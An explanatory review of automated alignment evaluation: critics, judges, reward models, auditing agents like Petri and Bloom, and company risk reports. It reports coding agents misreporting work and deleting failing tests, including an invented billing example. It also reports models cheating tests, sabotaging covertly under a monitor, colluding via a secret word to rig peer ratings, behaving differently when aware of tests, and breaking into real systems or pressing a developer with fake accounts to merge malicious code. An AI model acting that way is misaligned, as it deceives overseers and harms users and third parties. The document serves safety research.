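# Automated evaluation of alignment in language models: scalable, faithful and learnable critics

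## What an AI critic is and where the three requirements come from

In AI alignment research, a critic is a language model that reads a prompt and another model's response, then writes a critique describing what is wrong with the response. Researchers build critics to help people check models' work and to give the criticised model feedback it can learn from.

Alignment here means getting a language model to behave as people intend and in keeping with human values. In *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) cite the usual shorthand, "helpful, harmless and honest", and use "alignment" for almost all the training that comes after a model first learns to predict text. This broad use explains why much of the evidence on critics concerns mathematics, code or summaries, where the question is whether an answer is right, and much less concerns deception or harm.

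The three requirements come from *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, a position paper by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group proposed that aligning models stronger than their human supervisors calls for critics whose criticism is "scalable, faithful, and learnable". They ran no experiments and left open how to build such a critic.

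### Too many outputs, and outputs too hard to judge

Alignment has mostly relied on paid annotators, who write good answers for a model to imitate or pick the better of two responses. Cao and colleagues describe this as expensive at every step, and models now produce far more output than people can read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. Individual tasks have also become longer. If two specialists each attempted 50 new 32-hour tasks to provide a human comparison for a model's results, they would need 3,200 hours in total. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that this would easily cost more than a million dollars.

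Hiring more annotators does not help when they cannot tell good work from bad. Huang and colleagues expect this to happen once tasks become very complex and the model knows more than the expert. The expert then misses flaws in a response, or cannot say which of two responses is better, and the labels become noisy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI agents that do alignment research. They single out tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Random errors in labels tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but systematic errors do not, and a model that learns from human approval will end up making the mistakes its reviewers are least likely to catch. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but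 they argue that in alignment research, a mistake could go unnoticed until a misaligned model is released. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it explains why a critic that only imitates human reviewers would not be enough.

### Reward models, judges and critics

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to fix the refund calculation in a billing program. The agent changes the code and runs the tests. One test, which checks partial refunds, fails because the new code rounds the wrong way. The agent deletes that test, runs the others, and sends the user a three-paragraph report that ends "All tests pass." The deletion appears in the agent's command log but not in the report.

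The billing case is invented, but coding agents often misreport their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In a separate set of 339 claims, taken from cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted the error, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In a trace from *DecepEval* (2026) that is close to the billing case, an agent identified a defect, left it unfixed, and wrote "All tests passing" based on visible tests that did not cover it.

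Outright tampering with tests looks rarer in ordinary work. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists deleting failing tests among that model's faults. But *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps by coding agents and found no added markers to skip a test, and no case in which an agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. Difficulty makes a large difference. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that have no honest solution. Some newer models report their work more accurately. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

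A reward model, one kind of automatic evaluator, turns the prompt and the response into a single number, which is used as the training signal. It might score the billing report highly because the annotators whose choices it learned from liked confident reports, and nobody could tell this from the number.

A judge is a language model that grades as instructed. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge receives the prompt, the response and one criterion, and answers True or False. The response gets a fixed reward only if the answer is True. If the criterion is "the report describes the test results accurately", the result depends heavily on whether the judge also gets the log. Only some judges state reasons. A generative reward model gives its verdict as written text, typically after setting out its reasons (the rationale) or the criteria it applies. The two terms overlap in the literature. The survey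 *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the judge as the most common kind of generative reward model, while *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the two separately.

A critic's main output is a written critique, and a score is optional. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2024 to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, human trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques of naturally occurring bugs to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, partly because CriticGPT raised fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems.

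The same evaluator may not suit both training and human readers. Trębacz and colleagues argue that over-sensitivity is acceptable in a check used for training, because a missed error does more harm there than a false alarm. Programmers, however, soon stop reading a reviewer's comments if it often raises false alarms.

### How an evaluation becomes training

Three training methods recur in work on critics. The oldest is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model $r(x,y)$ learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to maximise

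$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $P_\theta$ the model in training and $P_{\mathrm{sft}}$ the same model before this stage. The second term penalizes $P_\theta$ for drifting away from $P_{\mathrm{sft}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It works straight from preference pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

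$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the reference copy as the baseline for both.

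Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another. If answer $i$ in the group earns reward $r_i$, its advantage, as Chen and colleagues write it, is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of about +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the first two likelier and the last two less likely. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal about which answer was better. The rewards can come from a reward model, a judge, or a program that runs tests.

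All three methods assume the evaluation is correct. Huang and colleagues point out that RLHF tacitly assumes perfect preference data and a perfect reward function learned from them. If annotators had preferred the billing agent's confident report to an honest one, any of these methods would have trained the agent to write more reports like it. The formulas also take only numbers or preferences, so somebody has to convert a written critique into a score or a revised response before these methods can use it to change the model.

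### The framework of Huang and colleagues

OpenAI introduced the term "superalignment" for the problem of aligning models more capable than people. Its researchers wrote in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that this was a problem for the future and that they could study it only by analogy. In their experiment a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, which typically ended up performing somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues took from this that a strong model can learn from flawed supervision, and defined superalignment as learning from noisy labels, in a scalable way, when the task is too complex for experts to annotate and the model is stronger than they are. Their framework is a loop:

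1. An attacker model writes prompts that the learner, the model under improvement, is likely to handle badly. Reinforcement learning can train the attacker, with a reward whenever the critic marks down the learner's response.
2. The learner responds.
3. The critic reads the prompt and the response and explains why the response is good or bad.
4. Training updates the learner on this feedback, or on feedback from a human expert where there is any.
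5. The loop starts again. It needs some seed prompts to begin with, and human experts supervise only a small proportion of the cases.

The attacker, learner and critic can be versions of one underlying model, so the critic may share the learner's blind spots. The loop can still work if the model is better at checking answers than at producing them, and Huang and colleagues cite theoretical work that treats this gap as what drives self-improvement. Trębacz and colleagues give a practical reason to expect the gap in programming: writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting an incorrect one usually takes a few targeted checks. For example, a log that shows a failed test is enough to refute the claim that all tests pass.

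Huang and colleagues then ask three questions about the critic. The first is whether it can criticise at all, which means giving relevant, informative reasons that distinguish good responses from bad ones. The second is how to ensure that a critique is faithful, and how to evaluate whether it is. The third is whether the critic can write critiques that are easy to use in improving the learner.

These questions only partly match the three adjectives. The third question defines "learnable", but "scalable" and "faithful" are left undefined. "Scalable" could mean efficient enough to cover a great many outputs, or able to assess work that the human supervisors cannot. "Faithful" could mean that the critic's claims about the response are true, or that its stated reasons are correct and actually produced the verdict. The paper relates faithfulness to self-evaluation, calibration and confidence estimation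 without elaborating.

Huang and colleagues call their proposal "a conceptual framework, which leaves many questions unsolved in implementation". They expect great difficulty in making the loop run smoothly in general, but think it feasible in specific cases such as mathematics and code generation. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since run a similar loop in safety training, with a simpler evaluator. Their *TriPlay-RL* trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn, with almost no human labelling. The evaluator classifies each response as unsafe, a bare refusal, or safe and helpful, scored −1, 0 and 1 for the defender. The defender gets no written explanation of what was wrong, so the evaluator is a judge rather than a critic.

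### Four critiques of one report

Imagine that four critics read the billing agent's report together with its log. All four object to the report.

| Critique | Is it true? | Does it identify the fault? | What could the agent do with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The partial-refund test failed and you deleted it before the last run. Restore it, correct the rounding, and report any test that still fails." | Yes | Yes | Make the repair and correct the report |
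| "The report gives a misleading picture of the work." | Yes | Only in general terms | Very little |
| "The new code puts the customer's name straight into a database query, so an attacker could read other accounts." | No: the code contains no database query | No | Guard against a flaw that does not exist |
| "Bad. The message is too long for a status report." | The message is long, and "bad" is the correct verdict | No | Shorten the message and keep the false claim |

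The vague critique is true but hardly learnable, because the agent cannot tell from it alone whether to restore a test, reword a paragraph or check its arithmetic. The invented security bug is specific and easy to act on, but acting on it wastes effort and leaves the deletion in place.

The complaint about length is harder to catch, because anyone who compared only the critic's verdict with a human label would count the critique as a success. Chen and colleagues describe how training can produce such critics. When the reward depends only on choosing the right response, a model learns that length or formatting often predicts the choice, and makes up plausible criteria to match. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) likewise warns that a written rationale often justifies a biased decision after the fact.

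The table has no column for scalability because a single critique cannot show it. A person could check this log in minutes, but not 100,000 such logs a day. If the agent had argued that the deleted test was wrong because it misapplied some country's tax rules, the supervisor might have been unable to tell whether that was true.

A critic can produce critiques of the first kind when it has the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's log and returns a judgement with evidence and reasons. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 59.71% when simply asked to find any. The detector also raised false alarms. For example, it objected to a report's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file was there.

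Human ratings of real critiques also show that strength on one requirement can come with weakness on another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. A larger share of the AI reviewers' points were significant, even compared with each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but a smaller share were correct. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports a related trade-off. OpenAI's contractors rated separately whether a critique covered the severe problems, whether it caught a bug planted in advance, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. A critic could usually raise its first two ratings just by writing more.

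## What an automated evaluation of alignment measures

An automated evaluator may give a low score because the response was poor, because the model could not do better, or because the model did something its user would have objected to. Evaluations often combine all three into one number, although only the third is an alignment failure in the strict sense.

In the billing agent example, checking whether the new refund code rounds correctly assesses the quality of the work. Testing whether the agent could have fixed the rounding, for instance by describing the bug clearly and allowing many attempts, measures its capability. Neither result explains why the agent deleted the failing test and wrote "All tests pass" when it could have admitted the failure. At that point, the report that looked best differed from the report that would have helped the user. Alignment concerns which of the two a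 model tends to write, a tendency researchers also call the model's propensity.

A good answer usually serves the user, but a perfect score for an agent's code doesn't show how the agent would have reported a failure. An agent that fixes a rounding error on its first attempt never has to choose between being honest and making a good impression.

Some capability tests look like alignment tests. In SHADE-Arena, testers instruct a model to complete a side task secretly while a monitor watches. An online discussion among researchers including Joe Needham gives success rates of 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase does not mean that Opus 4.6 is more inclined to sabotage, since the testers asked for it. But it does make a clean record weaker evidence of alignment, because a model that is better at hiding misconduct leaves fewer traces of it.

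The June 2026 progress report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, treats what agents can do separately from whether they would attempt harmful actions (METR, 2026). It also plots known incidents by deceptiveness and by overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. An agent that breaks out of its restricted environment and openly reports it scores high on overreach and low on deceptiveness. The billing agent edited only files it had access to, but it hid what it had done.

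An average also hides rare failures. If an agent falsifies one report in 10,000, a suite of 300 test conversations would miss this 97% of the time. At the volume of OpenAI's code reviewer, the agent would falsify about ten reports a day.

### Question lists, judges and models that rate one another

The least automated evaluation uses a fixed set of questions that people write, with an answer key. A program can score thousands of answers at almost no cost and repeat the test on every new model. But the questions stay the same while models change, and a developer may train on them, deliberately or not.

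In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to write the questions. Their *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* describes 154 such test sets, many made up of yes-or-no questions about a model's views and wishes, including whether it would want to avoid being shut down. Crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. In these tests, larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them. Using a model made tests much cheaper to write, but most of the questions still asked a model to describe itself, and that description can differ from how it behaves.

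A judge can assess open answers, so testers no longer need questions with a fixed answer key. They can give a model a realistic request and have the judge look for flattery, dishonesty or harm in the response. The result depends on how the judge interprets words like "harm". In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) accept that reasonable judges will disagree about such words, and have a group of models rate one another.

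Their method needs a set of models, a list of criteria that they call a constitution, and a collection of scenarios. Two models respond to a scenario without seeing the criteria. A third sees the criteria, comments on each response separately, and then picks the better one or declares a tie. It does this with the responses in both orders, and if it contradicts itself the comparison counts as a tie. The probability that judge $i$ prefers model $j$ to model $k$ is modelled as

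$$\Pr_i(j\succ k)=\frac{e^{u_i^\top v_j}}{e^{u_i^\top v_j}+e^{u_i^\top v_k}+\lambda_i e^{\frac12 u_i^\top (v_j+v_k)}}.$$

The vector $v_j$ describes model $j$'s disposition, $u_i$ describes how much judge $i$ cares about each aspect of it, and $\lambda_i$ is the judge's readiness to call a tie. From these estimates Chang and colleagues compute $T_{ij}$, the probability that judge $i$ would choose model $j$'s response as the best of all. The final scores $t$ satisfy

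$$t_j=\sum_i t_i\,T_{ij},$$

so each judge's vote counts in proportion to that judge's own score. The premise is that a model which lives up to the criteria is also better at recognising when others do. The last step converts $t_j$ into a rating of $1500+400\log_{10}(Nt_j)$ for $N$ models. With five models, a rating of 1500 corresponds to an equal share of 20%.

Chang and colleagues ran five models on a constitution for "universal kindness", and also asked each model to rate itself on the same criteria:

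| Model | Self-rating (1–7) | EigenBench rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.00 | 1563 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.13 | 1533 |
| GPT 4.1 | 6.50 | 1478 |
| Grok 4 | 7.00 | 1471 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 6.25 | 1420 |

Gemini's rating corresponds to a share of about 29%, and DeepSeek's to about 13%. Grok 4 gave itself full marks and finished fourth, while Claude gave itself the lowest marks and finished second. On a constitution for conservatism, the ranking by self-rating was the exact reverse of the ranking by EigenBench. This is a good reason to distrust questionnaires, although it does not prove that the other models' ratings are right.

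The ratings also depend heavily on the set-up. When Chang and colleagues gave each model five different personas, the persona explained 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model 21%. When they replaced the questions from the forum r/AskReddit with opening prompts that volunteers had written to a chatbot, Grok 4 rose from fourth place to second. They also tried to rig the vote by instructing some copies of a model to use a secret word and favour any response that contained it. These copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The other participants kept roughly the same scores relative to one another, but Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful instruction would let the colluding copies take over once they were a majority.

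Even if no model cheats, every model in the group might mistake polished warmth for kindness. Their votes would then agree and the rating would look precise, but EigenBench by design has no outside answer to check it against. Chang and colleagues present EigenBench as a measure of average-case alignment, not a search for rare and catastrophic failures, and most of its scenarios give a model no chance to do serious harm.

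### Auditing agents: Petri and Bloom

An auditing agent can create such opportunities. It invents a situation, plays the user and the surroundings, and changes its approach in response to what the tested model does. Anthropic used agents of this kind to assess Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in October 2025 it released one publicly under the name Petri. An audit goes as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction in ordinary language, such as "see whether the model admits it when it cannot make a test pass".
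2. The auditor, itself a language model, works out a scenario. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and invents tools for it to use.
3. The auditor and the target talk over many turns. When the target runs a command, the auditor makes up the result. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge reads the transcript and scores it.

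In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge scores 38 built-in dimensions from 1 to 10, including unprompted flattery of the user, concerning actions, admirable behaviour, and awareness of being evaluated. It also writes a justification that cites particular messages. This makes it close to a critic, but its criticism is meant for the people testing the model, and no step in the audit passes it back to the target.

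The first release of Petri came with results for 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Petri drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Models also tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for, sometimes when the companies were doing something plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. This suggests the models were responding partly to the kind of story they were placed in.

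Most of the changes in later versions were meant to make the stories more believable. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, newer models for comparison, and measures to make an audit look less like a test. Anthropic then donated the project. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, the third version separates the auditor's software from the target's so that testers can adapt either one, and an add-on called Dish imitates the conditions in which people use a model. For a coding agent, Dish uses the real system prompt and tools of a coding product. Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

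Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs, whereas Petri searches widely for anything worrying. The user describes the behaviour and can include examples. One model works out what would count as an instance of it, and the next stage writes scenarios meant to bring it out. An agent then runs the scenarios with the target model, simulating users and tools, and a judge scores every transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

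Anthropic published Bloom results for 16 models on four behaviours, with 100 scenarios for each: encouraging a user's delusions, instructed sabotage over a long task, self-preservation, and a model favouring itself when asked to choose between models. Because the model is told to commit sabotage, the sabotage results reflect its ability and compliance as well as any inclination of its own.

To check the judge, Anthropic's researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the model and the researchers ranked the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Agreement was strongest at the two ends of the scale, which helps because the headline figure depends on whether a score clears the threshold. But the 40 transcripts were spread over several behaviours,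 so few were near a score of 7, where a small disagreement would change the count.

An auditor can also produce bad behaviour that is weak evidence about the target. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an auditor for transcripts that a judge found concerning. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and often pressured the target to confess. They got better results by having a judge compare two audits of the same target and by including innocent targets. Trained this way, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and very rarely accused an innocent target.

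### From "no bad behaviour found" to "the model is aligned"

Suppose an audit comes back clean. To conclude that the model is aligned, one needs three premises:

- The tests cover the situations that matter.
- The model behaves in the tests as it would outside them.
- The judge recognises bad behaviour when it occurs.

If all three hold completely, the conclusion follows. In practice each holds to some degree, and the shortfalls multiply. Let $c$ be the chance that the tests include a situation in which a misaligned model would misbehave, $b$ the chance that it does so although it is in a test, and $j$ the chance that the judge notices. The audit then catches a misaligned model with probability $d=c\,b\,j$. If $q$ was the probability of misalignment beforehand, and an aligned model always passes, a clean result changes it to

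$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}.$$

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the audit catches 36% of misaligned models, and a clean result lowers the probability that a model is misaligned from 10% to 6.6%. If the model behaves well in nine tests out of ten because it recognises them as tests, $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and a clean result lowers that probability only to 9.3%, even with a good judge and a large library of scenarios.

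**Coverage.** One of the most serious failures of 2026 appeared in a capability test. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. At a rate of 9 in 43, a tester who ran the challenge five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no run that went beyond the exercise in this way.

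Testers therefore need both the right scenario and enough runs of it. Some behaviour also depends on context that nobody has thought to include. Companies' pre-release safety tests have missed such cases. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it noted minor misaligned behaviours that the company's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there were others.

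**Behaviour in and out of tests.** The simplest way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test, but this misses models that notice and don't mention it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) instead asked models to distinguish transcripts of real evaluations from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, and people achieved 0.92. AUC here is the probability of rating a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Both did better on agents' work than on ordinary chat. The result shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but it doesn't show that they act on it.

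Efforts to make tests more realistic have helped, though how much depends on how the effect is measured. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged one modified version of Petri less like a test than the original in 74% of comparisons. Training raised the realism score of Rosu and Wang's auditor from 4.6 to 14.0, close to Opus 4.6's 13.1, although they did not reward it for realism. Igor Ivanov, who designs such tests, finds that Petri's countermeasures work well against models' stated awareness of being tested, but look less effective on the same transcripts under Needham's method.

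Ivanov argues that it would do no great harm if models always expected a test, as long as they could not tell tests from real use. Their behaviour in tests would then be informative about their behaviour elsewhere. Events in 2026 count against the claim that this would do no great harm, because they show that a model can do real damage when it mistakes the real world for an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also reports that Claude models often assume a harmful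 situation must be an evaluation.

So test awareness can distort results in either direction. A model may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may do things in a supposed simulation that it would refuse to do to real people. Even people with the transcripts can find it hard to tell whether better behavior comes from improved training or from awareness of the evaluation. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the August incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about which of these explains why newer models behaved better.

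**Recognition.** Bloom's agreement with human labels is encouraging for obvious cases, but a judge can only assess the transcripts it receives. Anthropic began its search for security incidents with about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. An AI agent that helped select them overlooked a further set, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found that incident only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

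The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, roughly 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This shows that the procedure can detect cases like the known ones, but it is weaker evidence about misconduct that leaves no web address behind or that Claude would not regard as misconduct.

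### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies now argue from clean tests to low risk in their own safety documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers. "Pervasive" means that the model is misaligned in general, not only in particular contexts. The alignment assessment is one of four grounds for this conclusion. The others are experience with earlier Claude models, experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial, and an analysis of how the company trained these models. Anthropic judges that each ground alone supports at most "unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. Combining them this way is sound only if the grounds can fail separately. If earlier models also recognised their tests, experience with them has some of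 the same weakness as the new assessment.

Anthropic bases its case only partly on alignment. It also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings nevertheless rose from "very low" to "low".

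In March, METR had reached a similar verdict on the earlier Opus 4.6 report, agreeing that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also had similar reservations. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

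Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

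The agreement between Anthropic and METR is much less secure than their shared use of the word "low" implies. Anthropic offers evidence about what its models can do, what they tend to do and what would stop them. METR was persuaded mainly by the evidence about what they can do, which will probably become outdated first. By June, METR was reporting that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, without seeing the source code. Anthropic acknowledges among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than it believes, so the two sides agree that this weakness exists but differ over how much weight it deserves.

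Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Anthropic addresses such doubts by showing evaluators more. Five days before the review appeared, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that outsiders with deep access can examine the evidence and report their conclusions. The October reviewers began their work before this arrangement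 and did not have such access, so some of their doubts may reflect missing information. But the unpublished examples they did see made them trust the monitoring less, so there is no reason to assume that further access will be reassuring.

Even with access, evaluators still have to interpret the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing and verification is ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an increasingly powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. An evaluator with an employee's access can look for signs of this in the training data, but must then judge how much weight to give a good benchmark score.

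## Scalable in volume: cost, coverage and the errors that remain

A critic is scalable in the first sense if it can cover many outputs, tasks and criteria at a small cost per judgment. This is the easiest of Huang and colleagues' requirements to meet. In *JudgeLM* (2023), 100,000 judgments by GPT-4 cost about $4,000, or four cents each. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaces the judge with 80 synthesised programs. Labelling 20,000 pairs of responses this way cost about a fiftieth of what it would have cost with GPT-4, and a small reward model trained on the programs' labels reached 92.2% accuracy on one of the paper's two main test sets.

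The cost also depends on whether the judge compares responses in pairs or scores each one separately. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that the number of possible pairings grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring each response separately avoids this growth, but the judge may then miss subtle differences between responses.

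### From prompted models to trained evaluators

The earliest judges of this kind were general models such as GPT-4 with a suitable prompt. They needed no extra training, but researchers soon found that the judges' verdicts depended on the order and length of the responses, and on whether the judge had written one of them. Developers therefore began to train smaller, specialised evaluators. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presented Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model that compares two responses or assesses one, and writes a structured critique. The team tested it on 58 kinds of request. Huang's group at Tsinghua built a similar model called CritiqueLLM.

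Later developers used far more data. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 2.5 million training examples covering five tasks: choosing the better of two responses, finding the faulty step in a solution, checking an answer against a reference, checking an answer without one, and giving a rating. Their two FARE evaluators have 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. The larger one uses only 3.6 billion at a time, so it takes little compute to run.

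In training, the evaluator attempts each example four times. A program randomly picks one attempt that reached the correct verdict, or drops the example if none did. The evaluator then trains on the selected attempts and moves on to a fresh batch. The program checks only the verdict, so a critique that reaches the correct verdict for bad reasons can enter the training data.

| Test | FARE-8B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-20B | GPT-5 |
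|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (harder reasoning, two responses) | 55.7 | 64.3 | 59.4 | 84.9 |
| When2Call (use of tools, two responses) | 80.3 | 76.7 | 61.3 | 75.8 |
| ProcessBench (finding the faulty step in mathematics) | 63.5 | 84.4 | 73.9 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench-Hard (checking against a reference) | 78.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 90.5 |

FARE-20B was trained from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, so the difference between those two columns shows what the training added. After training, the small model matched GPT-5 at finding faulty steps but was still 20 points behind it at comparing responses to hard reasoning problems. None of these four tests is about honesty or harm.

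Fine-tuned judges have since become a common choice. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that these judges outperform prompted frontier models despite being smaller, and better resist common biases, but ask how well they handle newer models' responses and unfamiliar questions. A judge trained on last year's responses may need retraining, which adds to its cost. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers evaluators that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict. Each check can make the verdict more reliable but adds to its cost.

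### Why more judgments do not remove a bias

Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer responses and the judge picks the longer response 60% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the wordier model has a win rate of about 60%, give or take 10 points. After 10,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to 1 point, but the win rate is still about 60% when it should be 50%, and the narrow margin makes the bias look like a reliable finding.

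Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, compared random and systematic errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, ranked the models almost perfectly. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time, but its labels badly distorted the ranking of models better than itself, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and GPT-4 is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that in a two-choice task, if every model under test is right wherever the judge is right, the judge's ranking is the exact reverse of the true one.

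Testers can detect position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, as EigenBench does. On several tests, Xu and colleagues gave credit only if the evaluator chose the right response both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Atla Selene 8B, an earlier specialised judge, scored 12.4% on one of these tests. A judge can score that low only if the order affects its choices or if it consistently prefers the worse response. EigenBench's rule for contradictory verdicts removes much of the effect of order but doubles the cost.

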